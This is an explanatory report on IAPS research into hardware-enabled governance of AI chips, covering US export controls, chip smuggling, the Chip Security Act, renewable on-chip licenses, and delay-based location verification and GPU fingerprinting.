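# IAPS Research on Hardware-Enabled Governance of AI Chips

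## AI chips, export controls and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy

Hardware-enabled governance of AI chips is the proposal to use security features in advanced chips, their firmware or their housing to help verify or enforce rules about the chips' location or use. These features, called hardware-enabled mechanisms, might let a chip prove that it is still in the country it was sold to, or stop it from working once its license expires. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, has published designs for such mechanisms since 2024, often because large numbers of the best US AI chips reach China despite US restrictions on their sale.

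### The chips and the controls

A data-center AI chip is a processor that does huge numbers of simple multiplications and additions at once, which make up most of the work of training or running a large AI model. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), descended from the chips that draw video game graphics. The data-center versions have much faster memory and fast links to other chips, so an operator can use thousands of them for a single model. Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market, designs the H100, the H200 and the newer Blackwell generation. An H100 costs about $25,000, going by figures that Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, another think tank, used in rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*.

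The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls on dual-use goods (those with civilian and military uses), has restricted exports of these chips to China since October 2022. The concern is largely about military use. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), chairman Brian Mast argued that advanced chips already drive what happens on the battlefields in Iran, Russia and Ukraine, and that exporting countries need to be confident the chips don't end up with the Chinese military.

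BIS restricts exports of chips above certain technical performance thresholds. In 2022 the controls applied to China and a few other countries under arms embargoes. By January 2025, as Burga recounts, some form of restriction applied to all but 18 countries. The Trump administration has since loosened some restrictions. The main example, given by Chow (2026) in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, is its decision to let Nvidia sell H200s to China.

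### How BIS loses sight of a chip

An export license records where a chip is supposed to go, but finding out where it went is much harder. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), gave two reasons in an interview in *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026). First, American companies design most of the AI chips sold abroad, but factories in other countries make them, so a legally exported chip that is diverted to a forbidden place, user or use may never pass through a location where US law enforcement could stop it. Second, the designer often doesn't sell to the final user. A chip may go to a server manufacturer, then a distributor, then a reseller, and each sale is another chance for diversion.

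BIS looks for smuggling using trade and licensing data, intelligence, industry tips, companies' own disclosures and some visits to buyers overseas. These methods do catch people, but they depend on a small agency's staff and on paperwork, which smugglers can fake cheaply. Burga points out that anyone can set up a shell company online within hours for a few thousand dollars. Visits can fail too. *Pass the Chip Security Act*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece, describes a case in which the defendants allegedly staged dummy servers in a warehouse and used hair dryers to remove and reattach labels.

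Nobody knows how many AI chips have been smuggled. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimates that over 100,000 were smuggled into China in 2024. Tavenner quotes an estimate of over 450,000 for 2024 and 2025 together, enough for one or two of the largest AI supercomputers as of early 2026. These are separate estimates, so the difference between them doesn't measure growth. Indictments and journalists have exposed a little over ten smuggling schemes, which establish only a minimum. Estimates of any smuggling beyond those schemes come from statistical models, and they depend heavily on whether investigators have found half of the smuggling or a tenth of it.

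Few people now dispute that AI chips are being smuggled into China. At a Senate hearing on December 3, 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged that smugglers are getting computers with Nvidia chips into the country, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026).

### IAPS and its compute work

IAPS began as a team at Rethink Priorities, a research nonprofit. According to IAPS's *Compute Policy* page, its compute (computing power) policy team works on technical ways to enforce US export controls, on hardware-enabled mechanisms, and on information and supply chain security. Onni Aarne, who did compute governance research at Rethink Priorities, is a research lead at IAPS and its specialist in location verification. Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers wrote "Secure, Governable Chips", which CNAS published with IAPS in January 2024. The paper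 proposes on-chip governance, which applies policy through secure mechanisms built into chips or associated hardware. "Location Verification for AI Chips", by Asher Brass and Aarne, followed later that year. Aarne also co-wrote papers, released in 2025, on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG), a design that would let a chip make verifiable claims about its past and future behavior. IAPS has also proposed export auditors, private firms accredited by the US government that would check whether exported goods have been diverted.

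IAPS lists *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, the working paper behind the CNAS estimate for 2024, among its featured research. The case that smuggling is a problem and the case for the remedy therefore come partly from the same people, though that doesn't make the estimate wrong.

### The security ideas behind the proposals

All of these designs reuse a handful of ideas from computer security, and most people already carry working examples in a pocket.

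Firmware is the low-level software that starts and runs a chip. Users don't install it, but the chip can't work without it. Because firmware starts before any other software and the manufacturer can often update it after the sale, it is the natural place to add a new rule to existing chips.

The chip's owner might try to replace the firmware with a version that lacks the rule. Manufacturers guard against this with cryptographic signatures, which rely on a pair of keys, each a long number. The manufacturer keeps the private key secret and uses it to sign the firmware. Anyone with the public key can check the signature but can't create one, and the check fails if any part of the firmware has changed. A chip that holds the manufacturer's public key can therefore reject any firmware the manufacturer didn't sign.

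A chip can also have its own private key, which lets it prove its identity without revealing the key, much as a bank card does. ASF and GeoComply's *Leveraging Existing Location Verification Technology to Adapt Export Controls* describes a procedure in which a server sends an AI chip a challenge, the chip signs it with its private key, and the server checks the signature. If the challenge is a fresh random number each time, an attacker can't reuse a recorded answer. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* quotes an account of Nvidia's public documents that places the secret key on the die, the piece of silicon itself. GeoComply, which sells location checks, calls such keys unextractable, but Burga allows that a state-backed attacker holding the chips might extract keys, one chip at a time and at considerable cost.

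Remote attestation is a cryptographic proof, sent to a distant party, of which device is responding and what software it runs. Typically, the device computes a short fingerprint of its software, signs it along with the other party's challenge, and sends both back. The other party then compares the fingerprint with a list of approved versions. Some banking apps use remote attestation to refuse to open on a phone whose owner has modified the operating system.

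A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a processor, designed so that the machine's operator can't read or alter the code and data inside it. A familiar example is the part of a phone that stores a fingerprint. An app can find out whether the finger on the sensor matches, but it can't read the stored print. The appeal for AI chips is that a company could run a check inside the protected part without showing an inspector its model or its customers' data.

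All of this assumes that nobody has opened the hardware. Tamper-evident hardware shows lasting signs of interference, like a jam jar lid that pops up once the seal is broken. Tamper-proof hardware is meant to prevent interference. Tamper-evident hardware is much easier to build, but it only helps if someone inspects it and the seal is hard to replace.

### From a BIS rule to the Chip Security Act

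BIS took an early step toward location checks in its January 2025 rules, which created a status called National Validated End User. As one condition of that status, applicants had to be able to verify that their chips had not left the destination country. One possible method BIS named was delay-based location verification, which times a chip's replies to servers in known places to set an upper limit on its distance from them. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rules, so they now matter mainly as a precedent.

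There is little evidence that IAPS influenced BIS here, although Brass and Aarne had published on exactly this method the year before. Burga lists their paper as further reading, which shows that an advocate of such rules knew of it, but not that BIS used it.

After the change of administration, the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 still recommended exploring location verification features on advanced AI chips to ensure the chips are not in countries of concern. Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, and seven co-sponsors from both parties had already introduced H.R. 3447, the U.S. Congress' *Chip Security Act* (2025), on May 15, 2025, and Senator Tom Cotton sponsored a companion bill in the Senate. The findings of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025) give better detection of smuggling as a reason to loosen other controls, so that more partner countries could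 get larger shipments faster.

The Act's first version would have required location verification within 180 days. A July 2025 draft in the U.S. House of Representatives offered a choice of mechanisms. Huizenga's draft *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8*, which would have attached the Act to the fiscal 2026 defense bill that August, allowed a year.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised chip security bill 42–0 on March 26, 2026, according to *UNANIMOUS*, from Bill Huizenga's office. An indictment a week earlier helped the bill. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) notes that prosecutors had charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro over the alleged diversion of Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers.

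Under the committee text, an exported chip needs a "chip security mechanism", and the Commerce Department decides which kind. Huizenga offered much the same text to the fiscal 2027 defense bill in June 2026, as the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), and there the menu has four entries:

- periodic on-site audits or inventories at the approved destination;
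- periodic attestations by a US-headquartered company, its subsidiary or another entity that the Secretary of Commerce considers reliable, confirming that all the chips are accounted for (a company's word, that is, not the cryptographic kind of attestation);
- "ping-based" location verification, the Act's name for delay-based checks, through a trusted landmark server, meaning a server in a known place that times the chip's replies;
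- anything else that the Secretary finds can show "with significant confidence" that a chip has not gone to a destination of concern.

The Secretary may set different requirements for different regions and companies, so Commerce could comply with the Act using only inspections and company statements, without any hardware-enabled mechanisms.

Deadlines run from enactment unless noted. The May 2025 column follows *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), which compares the two bill texts.

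| Step | May 2025 bill | March 2026 committee text | June 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exported chips must have a mechanism | 180 days | 1 year | 1 year |
| Rule on reporting diversion or tampering | 180 days | 1 year | 1 year, but reporting is optional |
| Assessment of stronger mechanisms | 1 year | 2 years | 2 years |
| Commerce requires stronger mechanisms | mandatory | optional, up to 2 years after the assessment | optional, up to 2 years after the assessment |

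The June amendment adds two earlier steps, a report to Congress within 210 days and proposed regulations within 270. It also softens the reporting requirement, which the final rule "may include" under the amendment but "includes" under the committee's version.

Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, thinks these periods are far too long and points out that stronger mechanisms might not become mandatory until about four years after the Act passes. Rehman also objects to the word "periodic", because an operator who knows when the auditors are coming can move incriminating hardware. Nuclear inspectors make unannounced visits as well as scheduled ones for this reason. The point about inspections seems right, but the wording does not prevent Commerce from ordering them at short notice.

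Some limits in the U.S. House of Representatives amendment are important for the IAPS proposals. The amendment cannot be read as directing the Secretary to require a kill switch, geofencing (a feature that disables a chip outside a permitted area), or location verification that needs physical changes to hardware. It covers only data center chips outside the United States. The Secretary can also waive the requirements, with 30 days' notice to Congress, after finding, among other things, that they place an undue burden on American competitiveness. The remaining requirements are close to the location checks that Brass and Aarne proposed for existing chips, but far from requiring a renewable license for chips to run.

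As of early December 2026, the Act is not law. In July, Chow covered reports that the Senate would add it to its defense bill along with two other export control measures, the AI Overwatch Act and the MATCH Act. Beijing objected. By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defense bill (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). The last holdout, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott, first signaled support for the chip measures on December 3, according to a Politico report relayed by Political Wire (*Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). The next day, Faisal reported that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include all three measures and that the final text could appear within days. Congress has passed this bill every year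 for more than half a century, so the odds look good, but the measures could still be removed. A year earlier, Nvidia lobbied with White House backing to strip out another chip measure, the GAIN AI Act.

Meanwhile, Nvidia announced on November 30 that it would itself require "neocloud" customers outside the United States, companies that rent out AI computing power, to adopt its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for US government audits. Earlier that month, Newsroom America relayed an MIT Technology Review report that Nvidia had privately told Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the Act, that the Act's tracking requirements were technically feasible, while the industry was publicly opposing the bill.

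## "Secure, Governable Chips": the 2024 report with CNAS

The central idea of CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) is to make chips depend on a renewable license, which goes well beyond the Chip Security Act. Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers begin by arguing that export controls must be very broad to work, and that such broad controls drive customers away from US chip firms, alienate partner countries and push foreign companies to do without American parts. If chips could enforce the rules themselves, the government could restrict particular users and uses and leave the rest of the market alone.

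### The security module

Every high-performance data center AI chip would carry a security module, a component that checks the chip's firmware and license and can block the chip from operating. The checks go roughly like this:

1. Is the firmware valid, with the manufacturer's signature intact?
2. Is the firmware current? Last year's version also has a genuine signature, so without this check an owner could reinstall it and bring back a security hole that the manufacturer has fixed.
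3. Where the rules require an operating license, does the chip hold one that is for this particular chip and is still in date?
4. If any check fails, the module blocks the chip.

Because of the second check, an owner also can't refuse an update and keep using the chip, even if the update adds a new export rule. Aarne, Fist and Withers present this as an advantage. A foreign buyer might see it as the worst part of the design, because nobody can know when buying the chip what rules it will enforce three years later.

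The license is a key that the manufacturer or a regulator renews periodically, much like the product keys that unlock commercial software. A follow-up by Fist, Tao Burga and Vivek Chilukuri, CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), explains that a license could run for a fixed time or cover a fixed amount of work. In the second case, a meter on the chip would count operations and slow or stop the chip once it had used up its allowance.

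### Proving a claim and stopping a chip

The proposal has two halves, licensing and verification. In verification, a chip's user makes a claim that someone else can check, such as how much computation a training run used or which data went into it. A trusted execution environment keeps the user from faking the answer and the verifier from seeing the code or data. Verification can't stop anyone from using a chip, so Aarne, Fist and Withers want licenses for cases where the owner turns out to have acquired the chip in breach of export controls or the user refuses a legally required check.

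Suppose, for illustration, that a license lasts 90 days. A US company exports a chip to an approved data center in Malaysia, and on March 1 the chip gets a license that runs until May 30. On April 10, BIS learns that the buyer was a front and the chip is now in China. The issuer refuses the next renewal, and the chip works normally for another 50 days, until the license expires and the security module blocks the chip. This method doesn't require sending the chip an "off" signal, which a smuggler could block by unplugging the network cable.

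A shorter license would cut those 50 days, but honest customers would have to renew more often, and a failure at the issuer would hurt them sooner.

In this example, BIS had to learn of the diversion by some means other than the license, which is why the proposal also calls for a system to track who owns data center chips and for some inspections. Alternatively, the issuer could require new evidence of a chip's location before every renewal, so that a smuggled chip would lose its license by default, without any investigation.

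### What chips could already do

"Secure, Governable Chips" bases much of its feasibility argument on existing products. iPhones block unauthorized apps, Google remotely checks that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centers, and some video games use a security chip in the player's computer to catch cheats. Intel and IBM already sell hardware with features that customers unlock with a license. These examples show that the parts work in ordinary commerce, where the attacker is usually a thief or a cheating gamer, but not that they would withstand a government with a warehouse full of chips.

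The table draws on the December 2024 follow-up from CNAS.

| Part of the design | On Nvidia's data center chips by late 2024 | Still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware checks | Signature checks, and protection against reinstalling old versions | Resistance to an owner with physical access |
| Trusted execution environment | On individual H100s, with Blackwell to follow | Coverage of whole clusters, protection against tampering |
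| Metering | Counters for operations, memory use and links between chips | Readings that the owner can't falsify |
| Operating license | None in wide use | A license check that the chip can't run without |

Most of the right-hand column concerns physical security. In 2023, Nvidia said that "sophisticated physical attacks" on its H100 generation were out of scope. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) still lists robust protection against tampering, possibly by states, as an open challenge, along with privacy, cost and the many ways AI developers connect their chips.

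### Three settings, and the problem of the smuggled chip

The protection a chip needs depends on who has it. Aarne, Fist and Withers use "adversary" for anyone who tries to get around the mechanism, including an ordinary company evading a regulation. They consider three settings.

- **Minimally adversarial:** the holder will spend little on cheating and fears discovery. Signed, up-to-date firmware may be enough.
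- **Covertly adversarial:** the holder will spend more but still wants to hide it. Tamper-evident hardware can work here, provided that someone occasionally inspects it.
- **Openly adversarial:** the holder will spend heavily and doesn't mind being found out. Evidence of tampering is useless against such a holder, so the hardware has to be close to tamper-proof.

The proposed rollout follows the same order. Firmware updates would first add a simple license to exported chips, as an extra precaution for sales to places with a high risk of diversion. Tamper-evident hardware would come next, and later generations of chips would move toward full tamper-proofing, which would reduce the need for inspections.

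This staging makes sense for chips that stay where they are supposed to be, but it works less well for smuggled ones. A chip may start out with a reseller in Southeast Asia, in a minimally adversarial setting, and end up with a buyer in China whom no US inspector will ever visit. That buyer is openly adversarial, or close to it, and is the person the license is meant to stop. The early stages would therefore mostly deter buyers who can't hire good engineers. These buyers might be a fair share of smugglers' customers, but they are probably not the ones the US government worries about most.

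### 18 months to four years

Aarne, Fist and Withers estimate that leading firms could close the gaps, mainly in physical security, with 18 months to four years of serious technical work. Counting from January 2024, the 18-month mark passed in July 2025 and the four-year mark falls in January 2028.

No major chipmaker appears to have shipped the full design by late 2026. The closest product is Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, which *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes as a tool that lets customers prove the identity and location of their chips. Nvidia introduced it in 2025, and it now covers more than 100,000 data center GPUs, about as many as CNAS thinks smugglers took into China in 2024. It handles part of the verification but isn't an operating license, and Nvidia rejects the idea of a built-in shutdown.

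The estimate assumed that leading firms would try, and it remains untested because the biggest one has publicly refused. Industry statements are also weak evidence about feasibility. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the Chip Security Act's tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Newsroom America, while Nvidia was privately telling Representative Foster the opposite. Foster also said that Nvidia's people never put this in writing. Tracking a chip is also much easier than building a license check that can withstand attack by a state laboratory.

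After development, Aarne, Fist and Withers allow about four more years for chips with the new features to become widespread, which makes five and a half to eight years in total. Had the work begun in January 2024, such chips would become common between mid-2029 and early 2032. If it began in January 2027, they would become common between mid-2032 and early 2035. Aarne, Fist and Withers also warned that the need for highly effective controls could become acute within "several years" of 2024, so by their own estimates the full design could easily arrive too late.

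Older chips remain a problem in the meantime. *Can Hardware Save Us from Software*, a LessWrong post, points out that they need to be replaced or retrofitted, which gets harder as factories make more of them. But their share of computing capacity shrinks as the total grows. If the world's AI computing capacity doubled every year (again an illustrative figure), chips made before the change would supply only a sixteenth of it after four years, even if all of them stayed in use.

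A firmware license avoids most of this delay because it can go onto chips that customers already own, but it is less secure. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) follows up an earlier firmware design from the same research and acknowledges that sophisticated physical attacks could target single points of failure in that earlier design. The newer design would spread thousands of small security blocks across each chip, and each block would check the authorization independently. An attacker would presumably have to defeat a great many of these blocks, but only future generations of chips could include them.

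### The recommendations and what became of them

The most original of Aarne, Fist and Withers's six recommendations is an "advance export market commitment", in which the Commerce Department would promise chip firms future access to foreign markets if they build in a specified set of security features. It is modeled on the advance market commitment, in which a government guarantees a market for a product that doesn't exist yet, as governments have done for vaccines. Commerce might promise, for example, not to extend controls to new countries, or to relax its presumption against licenses for lower-risk customers in China. Firms lose so much revenue to export restrictions that the promise could lead them to fund the research without any public spending.

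Under the proposal in the December follow-up from CNAS, chips with secure location verification would keep the presumption of approval that then applied to exports to countries such as Vietnam and the United Arab Emirates, while chips without it would face a presumption of denial. The incentive is mostly to avoid a new restriction. Any such incentive has to remain in place for the years it takes to design a chip. BIS's January 2025 rules also tied easier exports to location checks, and the next administration announced their end after about four months, so a chip designer would be right to give such a promise little weight.

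The other recommendations were:

- an executive order setting up a working group under the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), to get the mechanisms into all export-controlled data center AI chips;
- NIST support for research outside the chip companies, for instance on tamper-proof enclosures;
- export licensing that depends on a chip's security features, together with official attempts to break the chips and a public prize for finding flaws in existing ones;
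- common policies and standards with allies, especially Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan;
- early work by chip firms on the security features.

Little of this seems to have happened as written. There is no sign of the executive order or the working group. In July 2024 the Senate Appropriations Committee approved a bill with a section directing Commerce to report on the feasibility of on-chip mechanisms for export control. The Chip Security Act's findings also resemble the market commitment in offering looser controls in return for better detection, but they don't bind Commerce. Nvidia acted fairly early on location verification, though it made Fleet Intelligence compulsory for foreign neoclouds only just before congressional hearings about smuggling. It is hard to say how much of this the paper caused. In October 2023, before the paper came out, BIS had already asked for proposals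 on hardware that could limit the training of large AI models.

### An owner with a workbench

All sides in this debate accept that the person holding the chip has a big advantage. The blog post *Smaller, Provable, and on Hardware You Own and Operate* cites a rule that Scott Culp of Microsoft published in 2000, which says that a computer is no longer yours once an attacker has unrestricted physical access to it. Chip licensing has to work against an attacker who bought the computer. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024) notes that current trusted execution environments are not secure against physical attacks, and researchers have since used such attacks to break the protections of several commercial ones.

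The most useful technical critique comes from the security researcher Chris Rohlf (2024), who argues that the implementation must be "near perfect" to have long-term value. The cost of getting around the license depends largely on whether an attack must be repeated for each chip. At about $25,000 each, 10,000 H100s cost $250 million. A software flaw that works on all of them and costs a hypothetical $5 million to find and exploit would add 2% to the bill, while extracting a different secret from every chip, at a hypothetical $25,000 each, would double it. Rohlf expects states to look hard for flaws that work on every chip, including by stealing source code and targeting the engineers who wrote it. The iPhone's security chip has resisted attacks well, but Rohlf thinks an adversary would invest far more in defeating export controls than anyone spends on unlocking phones.

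Aarne, Fist and Withers accept much of this. They say that existing technology needs hardening before anyone relies on it against a determined adversary, and that forced updates would let manufacturers patch flaws as they are found. Forced updates would be only a partial fix, because an attacker who has already bypassed the license check never needs to install the patch. "Near perfect" still seems too strong as a general standard, since a mechanism that doubled the cost of every smuggled chip would be well worth having despite being far from perfect. But Rohlf is probably right about flaws that work on every chip at once.

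### Kill switches and back doors

In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoor security risks" in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. Chinese regulators cited claims by US experts that the chips could track users' locations or be shut down remotely, according to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). In August the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2025) wrote that US chips may already contain features for license locking and usage monitoring. This is an unfriendly version of the feasibility argument above, that most of the parts are already in place.

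Nvidia denied the allegations in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which PC Gamer's *There is no such thing as a good secret backdoor says Nvidia* attributes to Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber Jr. Reber calls a hardware kill switch a permanent flaw outside the user's control, and compares it to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake. His historical example is the Clipper chip, an encryption chip that the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993 with a built-in way for the government to read the messages. Researchers found serious flaws in the chip, and it damaged trust in the systems it was supposed to secure.

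Aarne, Fist and Withers claimed that on-chip governance needs neither secret monitoring nor insecure back doors. On a narrow reading they are right, because their license is public, the buyer knows about it, and it gives nobody access to the buyer's data. The CNAS follow-up even uses the Clipper chip as an example of what to avoid. But Nvidia also objects to single points of failure, and that objection applies as much to an open, well-documented license as to a secret switch.

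A license system could go wrong in at least three ways. A thief who stole the key for signing licenses could issue them to smugglers, which would defeat the export control but wouldn't stop anyone's chip from working. An attacker who disabled the issuer for long enough could stop honest customers' chips as their licenses ran out. And a government could pressure the issuer to refuse renewals to a whole country during a trade dispute. Foreign buyers probably fear this last possibility most, and better engineering wouldn't remove it.

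The follow-up from CNAS has two partial answers. First, it doesn't advocate the power to shut a chip down at will, and licensing doesn't imply that power. With a 90-day license, however, a refusal to renew takes effect within 90 days, so the buyer only gets time to appeal or move the work elsewhere. Second, the follow-up suggests that creating a license could require the agreement of several parties, including governments and companies. This makes improper licenses harder to issue, but if everyone has to agree, any one party can stop a renewal. Letting any three of five parties renew a license would protect buyers better.

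The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warns of a risk to human life if chips in health care or critical infrastructure stop working without a proper backup. The 2024 proposal mainly covers data center AI chips, so it would exclude most of the medical scanners and radar systems that Nvidia mentions. It would still affect a hospital that runs its software in a rented data center.

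Supporters of the Chip Security Act have mostly conceded this point. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that backs the Act, replied to Nvidia that it doesn't want kill switches either, and pointed out that the bill can't be read as requiring them. This may well be good politics, but it leaves few people in Congress defending the licensing half of the 2024 proposal.

### Digital rights management for chips

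Rohlf also observes that the design looks a lot like digital rights management, which stops people from copying films or running unlicensed software. The comparison is fair, since in both cases a device enforces someone else's rules against its owner, but it is weaker as a prediction that the design will fail. One person who cracks a film can share the copy worldwide, whereas cracking one chip unlocks only that chip, unless the same attack works on others. The question is again how much an attack costs per chip.

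### Buyers who go elsewhere

Buyers who dislike the license can look for a chip without one. CSIS expects companies in countries such as France, Germany, the Netherlands and Israel to benefit as buyers come to associate US chips with built-in enforcement, even if those companies' products are no better. In DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act*, the trade group ITI accepts that companies may have good commercial reasons to verify where chips are, but thinks a government mandate would drive away the countries that should be core customers. Rohlf adds that any chip that performs similarly but isn't covered offers a way around the system, and that China was planning to start more than 18 semiconductor projects in 2024.

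Aarne, Fist and Withers reply that a few allied countries hold the whole supply chain for the most advanced chips, so only those countries would need to agree. This is a good answer to the worry about European or Israeli rivals, which would probably need the same factories, but it does little to address the worry about China, which is trying to build its own supply chain.

Whether licensing would reduce sales overall depends on what buyers could get without it. Buyers who could get the same chip with no conditions would have good reason to resent a license, but those who would otherwise get no chip might accept one. The 2024 paper addresses the second case. The H20 dispute suggests that suspicion of a kill switch can hurt sales whether or not one exists. Chinese regulators challenged Nvidia over a kill switch that Nvidia says doesn't exist, and they would have had a much stronger case if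 the chip had contained one.

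## Checking where exported chips are

Noticing that a chip has gone missing is much easier than using a license to stop a smuggled chip from working, which requires new hardware and a cooperative manufacturer. In IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from April 2024, Asher Brass and Onni Aarne conclude that a software change could let chips prove they are outside China. They think this would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years.

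### GPS, network addresses and timing

GPS is poorly suited to locating AI chips. Data centers are full of metal and radio interference, which can block the satellite signal. Civilian GPS signals are also unencrypted, so a transmitter can imitate them. Researchers have demonstrated this with about $200 of equipment, and a University of Texas team used fake signals to steer an $80 million yacht off course without its instruments showing anything wrong.

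Internet addresses are no more reliable. They indicate roughly where a device is, but the device's owner can route its traffic through another country, as people do to watch foreign television.

Brass and Aarne prefer delay-based location verification, in which a landmark server sends the chip a challenge and times its signed reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply proves that the chip is nearby. A slow reply could mean that the chip is far away, but also that the network is busy or the owner is delaying the answer.

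It is easier to show that a chip isn't in China than to locate it anywhere in the world. Locating a chip requires an agency to combine timings from several landmarks, and the owner can distort the result by adding delays. The agency can rule out China with a single exchange between the chip and one landmark, if the reply is too fast to have come from there. Adding a delay can only make the chip fail this test. CNAS (2025) also recommended this narrower test, using software that lets owners prove a chip is not in China.

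### A landmark in Osaka

Light travels through optical fiber at about 200,000 km per second, or 200 km per millisecond (ms). This gives the formula:

maximum distance in km = 200 × one-way delay in ms

Brass and Aarne apply the method to two imaginary chips sold to Japanese companies, using real delays between data centers. One chip goes to Tokyo, while the buyer of the other resells it to a company in Shanghai. The nearest landmark to both chips is in Osaka.

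| Chip's real location | Distance from Osaka | One-way delay | Limit at fiber speed | Limit at light speed in a vacuum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokyo | about 400 km | 4.665 ms | 933 km | about 1,400 km |
| Shanghai | about 1,360 km | 24.24 ms | 4,848 km | about 7,270 km |

At fiber speed, the Tokyo chip can't be more than 933 km from Osaka. The nearest point in China, on the border with Russia and North Korea, is about 960 km away, so the chip narrowly passes. A reply about an eighth of a millisecond slower would have failed. The Shanghai chip could be anywhere within 4,848 km, which covers most of China and all of Japan. That gives investigators a reason to ask where the chip is, but doesn't prove it is in China.

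The last column matters because radio and laser links through air or space are faster than fiber, carrying signals at close to 300 km per ms. No signal can beat a limit based on that speed, but the area within the limit also includes Shanghai, so a chip that really is in Tokyo fails the check. After trying this stricter limit on real delays, Brass and Aarne expect chips that are where they are reported to be to fail quite often, perhaps more than half the time.

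A chip can fail a location check even when it is where its owner says it is, because internet traffic rarely takes the shortest route. Brass and Aarne give the example of data that travels 11,050 km from Moscow to New York, passing through Stockholm twice, although the cities are 7,500 km apart. They also found that data took about 356 ms on average to make a round trip between Seoul and Shanghai, slightly longer than between Seoul and Bratislava, even though Bratislava is about nine times as far from Seoul.

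The best remedy is to put landmarks closer to the chips. If a chip in Tokyo responds to a landmark in Tokyo within 1 ms, it is within 300 km even by the stricter limit. Brass and Aarne would use a few landmarks for each region far from restricted countries, such as South America, and one for each major city or subregion in places like East Asia. Some locations would still be hard to verify. Gdansk in Poland is about 100 km from Russia's Kaliningrad exclave, so to rule out Kaliningrad, a chip there would have to respond to a local landmark within half a millisecond at fiber speed, or a third of a millisecond under the stricter limit.

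### Checking the $1 million estimate

Brass and Aarne think several dozen landmarks would be enough. They estimate that each server would cost $1,500 to $3,000 to set up and $2,000 to $6,500 a year to run, but they call these figures extremely tentative. At those rates, 50 landmarks would cost between $375,000 and $1.125 million over three years. The claim of under $1 million holds for most of that range, but not at the top.

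The figures cover servers, data center fees and maintenance. They don't seem to include the engineers who would write the chip software or the people who would investigate failures, who could easily cost more than the servers. The number of landmarks is also uncertain. AI Frontiers says fewer than 500 would give good accuracy worldwide. By the same arithmetic, 500 would cost up to $11.25 million over three years, which is only the price of 450 H100s at $25,000 each.

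### How the check can fail

An owner with skilled enough engineers can manipulate the timing by using a connection faster than the one assumed in the formula or by breaking into a landmark. Brass and Aarne accept that a determined state could get around the check, but they compare it to a spam filter, which is worth having even though some spam gets through.

The check also depends on the chip's private key staying secret. Someone who extracts the key can move the chip and leave another device to respond in its place.

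A chip might fail to respond to a location check because it is in a warehouse, broken, or disconnected by a smuggler. A missing response is informative only if someone knows which chips should be responding, so Brass and Aarne want a central registry of chips. Even with a registry, BIS would usually learn of a diversion after the chip had gone. The main benefit would be identifying the reseller before the next shipment.

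### Recognizing a chip without its key

One response to the key problem is to identify a chip by its physical quirks, since no two chips come out of the factory exactly alike. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel (2026) use a program that makes the many processing units on a GPU race to increase a shared counter. The order in which the units reach the counter differs from chip to chip and serves as a fingerprint.

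To keep an owner from replaying a recorded fingerprint, the program takes a random number, called a seed, that changes the race. Before the sale, the manufacturer would record each chip's fingerprints for many seeds. After the sale, a landmark would send the chip one of the unused seeds and check both the fingerprint and how long it took to arrive.

Tee and Happel tested 24 Nvidia H200s, with two seeds and ten runs for each. A single run identified the right chip 98.8% of the time, and the better match of two runs was right every time. The result is promising, but the sample is small. Nobody knows yet whether the fingerprints stay stable as chips age or at different temperatures, or whether they remain distinct across hundreds of thousands of chips.

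Speed may be the bigger problem, because each run takes about 2.9 seconds and the location check depends on differences of a few milliseconds. If an owner made the program run 1% faster, the 29 ms saved would be enough for a signal to travel an extra 2,900 km each way. Tee and Happel recognize that an owner might speed the program up, and they suggest developing many different fingerprinting programs so that an owner can't prepare for all of them.

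*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) also pairs a chip fingerprint with speed-of-light limits, to disprove a cloud provider's claim about where a machine is. In its test, one of the 169 servers that responded gave a physically impossible time because its registered location was wrong. The method discards a server whose timing is inconsistent with the rest, but a landmark network can't make that comparison when only one landmark is in range.

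### What a check reveals about a customer

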